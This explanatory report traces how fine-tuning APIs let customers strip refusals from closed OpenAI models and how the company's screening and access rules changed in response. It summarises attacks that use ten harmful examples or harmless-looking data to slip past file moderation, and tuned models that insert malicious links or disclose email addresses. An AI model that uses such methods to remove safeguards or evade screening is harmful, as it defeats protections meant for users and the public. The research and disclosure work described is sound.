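# How providers of closed AI models changed fine-tuning access after published attacks on their safeguards

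## What is hosted fine-tuning, and why can it undo a model's refusals?

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which an AI company retrains one of its own language models on a customer's data and runs the result for that customer. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish their weights. Models whose weights are kept private are called closed, and customers can use them only through the provider's service. To change a closed model, a customer needs a fine-tuning API, which provides hosted fine-tuning without handing over the weights.

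Providers also give their models safeguards by training them to refuse harmful requests and placing filters around them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed that a customer could remove most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, with less than 20 cents of training. Fine-tuning that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse is a safeguard-removal attack. The finding mattered beyond OpenAI because by January 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune their models in some way or had announced plans to. The brief, which Qi and Zeng co-wrote, concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of models with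 public weights.

### From an uploaded file to a private model

Fine-tuning a hosted model takes little work from the customer. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a file in which each line holds one sample conversation, ending in the answer the customer wants. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with fifty. The customer uploads it, picks a base model and starts a job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then returns a private identifier for the new model, and the customer's software uses that identifier in place of the ordinary model's name. OpenAI closed this service to new users in 2026, though existing customers can still train for a time.

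The customer never sees the weights and has little say over the training procedure. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran their tests, the only setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, lists this as one of four levels of access that an attacker may have. At this level the attacker can only upload data and observe the output, so the attack depends entirely on the data.

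OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists several methods, three of which matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable.

Preference fine-tuning trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. OpenAI uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for this, and its *Direct preference optimization* guide describes a setting between 0 and 2 that controls how closely the tuned model keeps to its earlier behaviour.

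Reinforcement fine-tuning applies to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and it needs no fixed correct answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains that the model produces several answers to each prompt, a grader that the customer defines scores them, and the provider shifts the model's weights towards the high-scoring answers.

### What the training optimises

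Supervised fine-tuning has a simple objective. Write θ for the weights of the original model, x for a prompt (including any standing instructions that come with it) and a for the answer the customer wants. With m examples in the file, training looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that solves

minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning changes the model to make the customer's answers as probable as possible, given the prompts. The term −log p grows as an answer becomes less probable. If the model already gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the term is about 0.1 and training changes the model little. If the probability is 0.001, the term is about 6.9 and training pushes the model strongly toward that answer.

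Nothing in this sum rewards the model for keeping its old behaviour. Earlier safety training affects the result only through the starting weights θ, and training on a small file with a consistent pattern can move the model away from them. DPO's extra setting keeps the model closer to its starting point, but the customer chooses its value.

### Why a few examples are enough

Developers put thousands or millions of examples into safety training, yet fine-tuning on ten can undo much of it, partly because safety training changes the model's behaviour so narrowly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model with public weights, which began its answers to 96.1% of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A token-by-token comparison with the version that had no safety training showed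 that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that starts with a refusal usually goes on as one, so the opening apology was enough to prevent most harmful answers.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer. The training loss is a sum with one term per token, and a term is larger when the model considers that token less likely. A model trained to refuse considers the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request very unlikely, but the later words ordinary. The early terms are therefore the largest and produce the largest changes to the weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the effect by training Llama-2-7B-Chat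 on harmful examples. The share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Refusals lasted better when the researchers changed the loss to limit how much training could alter the probabilities of the first tokens, which supports this explanation.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training mainly builds a route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and that further tuning disrupts this route but leaves the recognition in place. After they fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions dropped by only about 10%. Traces of the refusal were still measurable inside the tuned model,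 and swapping internal signals between the original and tuned versions suggested that refusal turned into compliance at the last layer. A few safety examples brought the refusals back, which would be hard to explain if tuning had erased them.

Guo and colleagues also found that randomly chosen examples did about as much harm as the examples that conflicted most with the safety training. This is evidence against a rival explanation they tested, that a few such unusual examples in an otherwise harmless file do the damage. If the result holds for closed models, a provider cannot solve the problem by removing a few unusual examples from a customer's file.

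In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the stock refusals that developers teach. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its answers to ordinary requests made up about 1%. In their experiments, a model learned a stock refusal as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps, and they argue that later training overwrites it just as easily. Teaching refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request helped only in part. On one 7-billion-parameter model, 58.7% of answers were harmful after further tuning, compared with 74.8% with stock refusals. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) presents a theorem of "elasticity", under which a model that is tuned further tends to keep the behaviour it learned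 from the larger dataset. This is a reason for pessimism because safety data is tiny compared with the text on which a model first trains.

These explanations fit together fairly well, but they rest on measurements that require access to a model's weights, so the evidence comes from models whose weights are public, many of them small. Outsiders can observe only how a closed model's behaviour changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also warns that the results hold for selected models and settings, and do not show that safety as a whole is merely a filter added on top. The behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo is at least consistent with these explanations. Stanford HAI notes that after tuning it answered kinds of harmful request that were not in the training file, which suggests that training removed a general restraint and taught the model little that was new.

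Customers can also weaken a model's refusals without intending to. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

### Where a provider can intervene

A company that hosts the training sees every step of it, and it can act at four points.

1. Who may train. A service can be self-serve, meaning open to customers through the ordinary developer platform without an application or a contract. It can also have gated access, which the provider grants only to selected, approved or verified customers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) opened that model to developers on all paid tiers. For reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model, OpenAI limited access to verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*.

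2. What data the service accepts. Training-file moderation is automatic screening of the customer's examples before training starts. In August 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* described two such screens, the company's general moderation tool and a second system that ran on GPT-4. Screening of this sort is usually a pointwise check, which judges each example separately. It also obliges the provider to inspect data that customers may regard as confidential, a cost that Qi, Zeng and colleagues point out.

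3. How the tuned model behaves in tests. In a post-tuning evaluation the provider puts harmful requests to the new model before the customer may use it, and blocks the model if it fails. OpenAI does this now, and so does Microsoft, which also screens the training file.

4. How customers use the model afterwards. Every request still passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor or filter the traffic and withdraw a model. A developer that publishes its weights has no such option.

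Restricting access turns away legitimate customers, screening data reduces privacy and causes some false alarms, and monitoring can only catch misuse once the model is in service. Providers could also alter the training run, for example by adding examples of refusals to every customer's data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it reduced the damage but did not restore the original level of safety.

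### How researchers score harm

Whether a safeguard held is a matter of counting. The researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the model before and after tuning, and a second model, the judge, scores each answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues built a much-used set of requests from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies: 11 categories with 30 requests each, 330 in all. Their judge was GPT-4. They gave it the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and it returned a score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers score 5:

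harmfulness rate = (number of answers scoring 5) ÷ (number of requests)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate was 1.8% before the attack and 88.8% after it, or about 6 requests out of 330 against 293.

The harmfulness rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose a model answers ten requests and the judge scores the answers 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. If only a 5 counts as harmful, the rate is 20%. Zhang and colleagues count every score of 3 or more, which gives 50%. Qi, Panda and colleagues call the same calculation a harmfulness rate when nobody is attacking the model and an attack success rate when somebody is. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same requests, judge and cut-off.

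In tests by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0% and 5.5% before any tuning, depending on the standing instructions sent with each request, so rates before and after tuning should be compared under the same instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their score doesn't account for how much damage an answer could do in practice, so a crude insult and working instructions for a serious crime can each add one to the count.

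### Linking a provider's change to a disclosure

Researchers can tell from scores that a service's behavior has changed, but not why the provider changed it, and providers rarely explain. For example, OpenAI's August 2024 announcement for GPT-4o mentioned automated safety tests of tuned models and monitoring of their use, but gave no reason for either beyond preventing misuse. Researchers often know little more. Qi, Zeng and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, but could write only that some mitigations "may be deployed" as a result.

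Claims that a company responded to an attack therefore need grading by the evidence behind them. The strongest grade is a stated link, where someone at the company or among the researchers who reported the problem says that the disclosure led to the change. Such a statement can still be self-serving, since both sides benefit if people believe the report was heeded. An observed change is weaker evidence of cause. A researcher repeats a test and gets a different result, which shows that something in the service changed, but the company may have acted for its own reasons or replaced the underlying model in the meantime. The weakest grade is timing only, where the change came after the disclosure and nothing else connects them.

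OpenAI announced its training-file moderation in August 2023, two months before Qi, Zeng and colleagues published their paper, so the paper cannot have prompted it. A later change in how strict the moderation was could still be a response to the paper.

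## What did OpenAI change after the disclosures of late 2023?

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on 22 August 2023. By the end of the year, three groups of researchers had reported that customers could use its fine-tuning service to weaken a model's refusals. In the best-documented change, OpenAI had begun to filter some harmful prompts by early November, after researchers reported an attack on GPT-4. The filter still let through the researchers' own training examples.

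### The safeguards at launch

OpenAI's earlier fine-tuning service used GPT-3 base models, which continue a text and had not been trained to refuse requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a chat model that OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests, and fine-tuning it on customers' data could weaken that training. At launch, OpenAI said it screened training files with its Moderation API and a system running on GPT-4 to preserve "the default model's safety features".

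These safeguards all applied to the uploaded file. OpenAI mentioned no test of the finished model and no special monitoring of its use. It also did not say how many suspect examples would stop a training job, or what confidence threshold its screens used to flag one. It seems to have assumed that a model trained only on acceptable data would stay safe.

Training cost $0.008 per thousand tokens, so three passes over a 100,000-token file cost $2.40. OpenAI promised to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 that autumn.

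### October: ten examples against GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo while the launch screening was in force. Fine-tuning on only ten openly harmful examples raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and its average score on their five-point scale from 1.13 to 4.75. The rate was similar with 50 examples (87.0%) and 100 examples (91.8%), and the number of passes through the data also made little difference.

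The attack cost less than 20 cents, which at the launch price paid for at most 25,000 tokens of training. The model trained on the file five times, so the file held no more than 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. OpenAI could not have relied on high spending or unusually large uploads to detect an attacker.

As far as the researchers could tell, the attack triggered none of OpenAI's safety measures. To find out whether better screening was possible, they ran the 100 openly harmful examples through four other tools: OpenAI's public Moderation API, the toxicity detectors Perspective API and Detoxify, and the GPT-4 judge they also used to score answers.

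| Screen | Flagged among 100 openly harmful examples |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own screening of the training file | none |
| Moderation API | 17 requests, 21 answers |
| Perspective API | 4 requests, 17 answers |
| Detoxify | 6 requests, 27 answers |
| GPT-4 judge | all 100, each with the highest harm score |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had said that it passed training data through the Moderation API, but the API flagged at least 21 of the examples when the researchers called it themselves. OpenAI would have stopped this file if it had rejected every file with a flagged example. It may have tolerated some flags or set a higher threshold for flagging. Qi and colleagues guessed that the deployed system "might be much more conservative" than the public API.

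The judge's result is more awkward for OpenAI because the company's second screen also ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised all of these examples when the researchers gave it the usage policy and a scoring guide. OpenAI did not publish what it told its own GPT-4 system to look for, or what it did with the answers.

A stricter screen would also stop some legitimate customers, such as a company that needs abusive messages in its file to train a model to sort them. The researchers did not measure how many such files their judge would have rejected, so its perfect score on harmful examples does not show that OpenAI could have used it unchanged.

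Another set of ten examples, none of them openly harmful, raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the screens, including the judge, flagged any of them. Ordinary training data also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% after tuning on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after tuning on Dolly, a similar set. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among those where refusals weakened most. Qi and colleagues expected a "cat-and-mouse game" in which better screening would push attackers towards data that looks harmless.

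When their paper came out, the researchers were still discussing safer fine-tuning with OpenAI, which had supported their work with a grant of API credits. They planned to release their code but withheld the harmful requests and answers. They warned that a fix by OpenAI might make their results impossible to reproduce, but said this would be acceptable if it made models safer.

The researchers did not report a fix. One of them, Peter Henderson, described the findings again on 2 November in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) and mentioned no change at OpenAI. This is weak evidence that OpenAI made no change, because the company could have changed its screening without telling him.

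### November: GPT-4, tested with OpenAI's cooperation

In October 2023, it still seemed possible that attackers could not modify GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model. Debates about regulation assumed this of the most advanced systems, and Qi and colleagues wrote that it "may be true for GPT-4". One might also have expected a more capable model to resist harmful fine-tuning better.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning could remove GPT-4's safety training. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training that penalises a model for harmful answers. The researchers, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, worked with OpenAI on red-teaming, attacking the system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the general public. The researchers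 had the same limited control over the training as Qi and colleagues.

The researchers tested GPT-4 with 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. Before tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 4 of them (6.8%). After tuning on 340 examples, it gave harmful answers to 56 (94.9%). With so few requests, the second figure is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 98%), but chance cannot explain a rise from 4 to 56. The first figure may overstate how often the original model misbehaved, because the researchers considered three of the four requests it answered only ambiguous violations. The four concerned gambling promotion, tax advice, a multi-level marketing email and an advertisement for payday loans.

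This success rate differs from the harmfulness rate that Qi and colleagues used. Zhan and colleagues relied on a human labeller and counted partly harmful answers as well as fully harmful ones, including answers that helped the user while discouraging them. The rates of 94.9% for GPT-4 and 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore show that both models lost most of their refusals, but not that the stronger model was easier to attack.

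The tuned GPT-4 also kept nearly all its ability. It scored 81.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 82.0% before tuning and 69.0% for the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its score fell from 37% to 35% on a test of school mathematics and from 85.1% to 82.1% on a common-sense reasoning test. An attacker would therefore have had a stronger model than the one Qi and colleagues had tuned. Zhan and colleagues put the cost of the whole attack at under $245, including about $63 for training, which they had to estimate because OpenAI had set no public price for tuning GPT-4.

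The tuned model still tended to refuse when the researchers asked directly for especially dangerous information of a kind not in the training data, and they got answers only after further prompting. In their weapons test, the original GPT-4 refused even after the same prompting.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, which they say "implemented a set of mitigations". When they reran their method, they found that OpenAI was filtering some harmful prompts, which made it harder to remove the model's refusals. However, their training examples still passed.

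This is the clearest case of a response in 2023, and it meets two of the three grades of evidence. The link is stated, because researchers who worked with OpenAI on the tests describe the mitigations as following their report. The change was also observed, because a rerun gave a different result. The researchers did not describe any mitigations except the filtering, or say whether OpenAI also applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They reported no success rate for the rerun, so the filter's effect is known only from their remark that it made an attack harder.

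### December: harmless-looking data against GPT-4

On 20 December the research organisation FAR AI published a third set of findings, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several datasets that looked harmless. One version of GPT-4 tuned only on such data answered 81% of the harmful requests they tried, sometimes after simple changes to the prompts. The requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, so the figure cannot be compared directly with those from October and November. Qi and colleagues had already weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo’s safeguards with ordinary data, and this result extended that finding to GPT-4.

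Pelrine and colleagues summarise their work by saying that 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones can remove GPT-4's core safeguards. The two numbers describe different things. The figure of 15 comes from a test in which they trained the model to give slanted answers about a politician, a new harmful behaviour that a model can learn while still refusing to help with a crime. They also produced a model that inserted a malicious link into its code in two out of three test questions, and another that gave correct email addresses for at least 10 of 20 AI researchers. These results show that fine-tuning could cause harm in ways other than removing refusals, but they do not measure how many refusals were left.

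### When did OpenAI add the filter?

Zhan and colleagues posted their paper on 9 November 2023 and a revised version the next day. Both versions contain the same passage about OpenAI's mitigations, including the remark that the examples still passed the filters. OpenAI had therefore started filtering by 9 November, about eleven weeks after it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning. The exact start is unknown because the researchers gave no dates for their tests.

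It is unclear whether OpenAI changed a finished service or one still in preparation. In the introduction to the 9 November version of their paper, Zhan and colleagues described their tests as part of a "pre-release red-teaming effort". They removed that phrase from the 10 November version without explanation, though they still stated in the section on disclosure that they had done the work in collaboration with OpenAI. If they had tested a preliminary version of the service, the new filter may partly reflect ordinary product preparation. Even so, OpenAI strengthened its checks after hearing about the attack, since the researchers noticed the filtering during their rerun.

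It is unclear whether OpenAI tightened the filter after that. Pelrine and colleagues obtained GPT-4 models trained on slanted answers and malicious links, so OpenAI's checks had let those files through. But their post doesn't date the tests, so they may have uploaded the files before or after OpenAI added the filter. The stated link and the observed change both cover only what OpenAI had done by 9 November.

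### OpenAI's side of the story

Nearly everything known about these changes comes from the researchers who attacked the service, and none of them quotes OpenAI on what it changed or why. This makes it hard to judge how much outside pressure affected the company's plans. OpenAI had promised GPT-4 fine-tuning before any of the papers appeared, and it might well have introduced a stricter filter for that model without that pressure. Its decision to work with outside red-teamers suggests that it was already looking for weaknesses.

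Zhan and colleagues' claim to have prompted a fix deserves some extra credence, even though such claims can be self-serving, because they reported in the same paragraph that the fix had failed to stop their own examples.

There is less evidence of how OpenAI responded to the December findings. Pelrine and colleagues' post mentions no reply from OpenAI and no fix for the harmless-looking data. Stricter file screening would not have solved that problem, because the files contained little that a screen could flag. In August 2024, OpenAI mentioned safety tests of fine-tuned GPT-4o models. These tests could catch some of the damage regardless of which data caused it, but only their timing links them to the FAR AI work.

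## Who could tune which OpenAI models, and why did the service close?

OpenAI changed who could tune its models several times. After the disclosures of late 2023, it kept GPT-4 tuning to a small programme, but within a year it let every paying developer tune its newer flagship, GPT-4o. It later did the same for the GPT-4.1 family. On 7 May 2026, it began to close its self-serve fine-tuning service. OpenAI had named safety as one of two things that needed to improve before more developers could tune GPT-4, but the reasons it gave customers for the closure concerned price, speed and demand.

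OpenAI opened its models to tuning in this order:

| Model | Date | Who had access | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 August 2023 | Developers generally (self-serve) | Developers and businesses had asked to customise it |
| GPT-4 | Before 9 November 2023 | Outside researchers working with OpenAI | Red-teaming, according to the researchers |
| GPT-4 | Announced 6 November 2023 | Experimental programme; active GPT-3.5 tuners would be able to apply | Weak gains so far; quality and safety still had to improve |
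| Custom versions of GPT-4 | Announced 6 November 2023 | Selected organisations with very large datasets | Some organisations needed more than fine-tuning |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Mid-2024 | Experimental programme | Testing the service and learning how customers used it |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 July 2024 | All paid tiers by 20 August | Better performance on specific tasks |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 20 August 2024 | All paid tiers | One of developers' most requested features |
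| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | Self-serve | None in the release note |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7 May 2025 | All paid tiers | None in the release note |
| o4-mini (reinforcement fine-tuning) | 7 May 2025 | Verified organisations | Customising a reasoning model |
| GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning) | By October 2025 | Dozens of customers in a private beta | Refining the method before a wider release |

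### Self-serve GPT-3.5 Turbo, selective GPT-4

Before OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, early testers mostly used it to control the tone, language or format of answers. Some shortened their prompts by up to 90%, because the tuned model no longer needed long instructions. OpenAI also reported that a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match the untuned GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks, which made it attractive to customers who found GPT-4 expensive. By 20 September, customers could choose among three GPT-3.5 models, according to a 2023 report by The Decoder.

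OpenAI had promised GPT-4 tuning for that autumn, but at its DevDay conference on 6 November it announced only an experimental access programme, without open sign-up. Developers already tuning GPT-3.5 would see an option to apply in their fine-tuning console "as quality and safety for GPT-4 fine-tuning improves". OpenAI set no date and did not say how it would choose among applicants. On quality, it said preliminary results showed that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before tuning meaningfully improved on the untuned model, but it did not explain the safety concern.

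On the same day, OpenAI launched Custom Models, a programme for organisations that wanted more than fine-tuning could do. OpenAI researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for the client's field, and could change every step of the training, including the later reinforcement learning that shapes how a model answers. Each client had exclusive access to its model. OpenAI aimed the programme at organisations with private datasets of "billions of tokens at minimum". A billion tokens would fill over two million pages, based on OpenAI's estimate that 128,000 tokens fill more than 300. By contrast, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a file of at most 5,000 tokens.

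Custom Models allowed much deeper changes than the fine-tuning API, but it was poorly suited to attackers because a client who wanted to remove a model's refusals would have had to work with OpenAI's own researchers to do it. API customers uploaded a file, and only automated systems could block a harmful one.

Some outside researchers could also tune GPT-4 before most developers could. Zhan and colleagues, whose tests led OpenAI to filter some prompts, posted their results three days after DevDay. Pelrine and colleagues published theirs on 20 December, when OpenAI had still not made GPT-4 tuning generally available.

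### Wider access in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, six months after Qi and colleagues published their attack, OpenAI added features to the self-serve service. Thousands of organisations had by then trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). If that means at least 200,000 models, customers were training nearly 900 a day, too many for staff to examine one by one. The service now saved a copy of the model after each pass through a developer's data, and developers could compare versions side by side and choose training settings from a dashboard as well as through code. OpenAI did not mention safety in the announcement.

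It also expanded Custom Models by adding assisted fine-tuning, in which OpenAI's staff helped clients use methods that the API did not offer. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, had worked with OpenAI for several weeks to tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported a 35% improvement in the quality of conversation summaries and a 33% improvement in recognising what callers wanted. Harvey, which makes legal software, had commissioned a more extensively customised model, trained on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. In 97% of cases, lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's. OpenAI was promoting its own service and gave few details of how it measured these results, but they suggest that customers could improve GPT-4 considerably with enough data and expert help. OpenAI predicted that "the vast majority of organizations" would eventually develop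 customised models.

On 20 August 2024, OpenAI opened GPT-4o tuning to all paid tiers, after testing the service with a handful of trusted partners over a couple of months. One partner, Cosine, built a coding assistant on a tuned GPT-4o that scored 30.08% on the full version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The highest earlier score was 19.27%. Another partner, Distyl, took first place on a test of turning questions into database queries. OpenAI mentioned automated safety tests and monitoring, but presented the launch mainly as a response to demand.

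The new service was also cheaper, at $25 per million training tokens, compared with $45 for the earlier GPT-4o version and $90 for GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*. Every organisation got a million free training tokens a day until 23 September. The amount of training that Qi and colleagues bought for their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost at most about 63 cents on GPT-4o, and nothing during the free period.

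The wait between a model's release and the start of fine-tuning access also became shorter. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-4o was released in the API on 13 May 2024 and became generally tunable more than three months later. GPT-4o mini became tunable five days after its release, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were tunable on the day of their release in April 2025. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of that family, became tunable for all paid tiers on 7 May, as McKay (2025) reported for the news site Maginative. By then OpenAI was treating supervised fine-tuning as an ordinary feature of a new model.

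OpenAI did not extend public fine-tuning to GPT-5. It listed no tuning for the family at its release on 7 August 2025, and the release notes for its successors up to GPT-5.6 list none either. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* describes work with "dozens of customers" in a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, ahead of a wider release, and InfoQ (2025) reported the same beta in October. In August 2026, OpenAI still listed only GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as tunable, and it gave no reason for leaving out GPT-5. The newest models on the public list were therefore already more than a year old when OpenAI announced the closure.

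### Why did OpenAI hold GPT-4 back?

The best-documented explanation is that fine-tuning produced weak gains. OpenAI gave this reason in November 2023 and repeated it in August 2024, when it recommended that developers tune GPT-4o instead. SK Telecom's experience is consistent with this, since its improvements took weeks of work with OpenAI's staff and techniques not available through the API.

Weak gains from tuning GPT-4 do not fully explain why developers had to apply, since OpenAI could have opened it to everyone and let customers pay to find out whether it helped. But companies often hold back a product that would disappoint most buyers, so the application process is not evidence of a hidden concern.

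OpenAI also stated safety as a condition, but did not connect it to any particular disclosure. Qi and colleagues had published their paper in October, but it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of the GPT-4 attack at DevDay. The only evidence that either paper affected the GPT-4 programme is therefore timing.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-3.5 Turbo counts against the idea that the attacks were driving its access policy. Tuning on ten examples had removed that model's refusals, yet on the day OpenAI announced the restricted GPT-4 programme, it cut the price of using a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by 75% for prompts and 62.5% for answers, and left tuning open to everyone. It may reasonably have wanted a higher standard of safety for a stronger model, but it did not say so. In August 2024 it opened tuning of a different model, without saying that its new safety tests had met the condition it set for GPT-4. The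 changelog records no general release of GPT-4 tuning.

Cost probably kept some customers away. By August 2024 GPT-4 cost more than eleven times as much to fine-tune as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a tuned GPT-4 cost 15 times as much to use. But high prices would have limited demand without an application process, and OpenAI did not cite cost as a reason for restricting the experimental programme. It did cite cost for Custom Models, which it called "very limited (and expensive)". That programme also took up researchers' time, so OpenAI could have served only a few clients whatever it thought of the risks.

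### The closure of 2026

OpenAI closed the service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers that organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could, without prior warning, no longer start one. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can no longer create jobs from 6 January 2027. Sawers reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026) that OpenAI will add no models or features to the platform in the meantime.

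Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI had already scheduled some of these retirements when it sent the notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026, gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI had announced that date on 22 April, two weeks before the closure, and said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

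Until 14 October, OpenAI had set no shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-4o or the larger GPT-4.1 models. It then announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. By 14 January, OpenAI will have retired every model on its August 2026 tuning list, although it says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

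OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It did not explain why it gave only three months in this case. It also gave about three months' notice for an old text-to-speech model, tts-1, so the short notice is weak evidence of a safety problem with tuned models in particular.

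The timeline covers the self-serve platform but omits Custom Models and the private GPT-5 beta, so it leaves open whether OpenAI will keep tuning models for selected clients.

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers. In the passage Sawers quotes, the company wrote that GPT-5.5 and other recent models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier models. It added that customers could now get results more cheaply and quickly by writing prompts, and so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same wording. A customer posted the part of the email about dates in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

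Neither these passages nor OpenAI's public timeline mentions safety, misuse or the published attacks. The page containing the timeline refers to safety only in general remarks about replacing old models with "safer and more capable" ones and about how much notice customers can expect.

### Did newer models make tuning unnecessary?

OpenAI's explanation makes economic sense, because tuning saved most customers money only under certain conditions. At the prices of November 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.001 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.002 per thousand tokens of answer. A tuned version cost three times as much. Suppose a task needs a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, and tuning makes it possible to shorten the prompt by 80%. Indeed, a job-search company, achieved a cut of that size when it tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write recommendations to job seekers. The cost of one request is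 then

untuned: 2 × $0.001 + 0.2 × $0.002 = $0.0024

tuned: 0.4 × $0.003 + 0.2 × $0.006 = $0.0024

The two costs are equal even before adding the cost of training. If tuning shortens the prompt by 80%, it saves money only when the original prompt is more than ten times as long as the answer.

The larger saving came from replacing a stronger model. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so the same request with the full prompt would have cost $0.072, thirty times as much as with the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. This advantage disappears once an inexpensive untuned model can do the task well. OpenAI had found something similar in 2023, when tuning improved GPT-4 less than it improved a weaker model.

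Price trends in 2026 only partly support OpenAI's claim that prompting had become cheaper. A customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that new models had brought "huge hikes" in price. But on 30 July, after the closure notice, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its model for efficient high-volume work, by 80%. The published passages from the email don't compare costs or give usage figures to check against those of April 2024.

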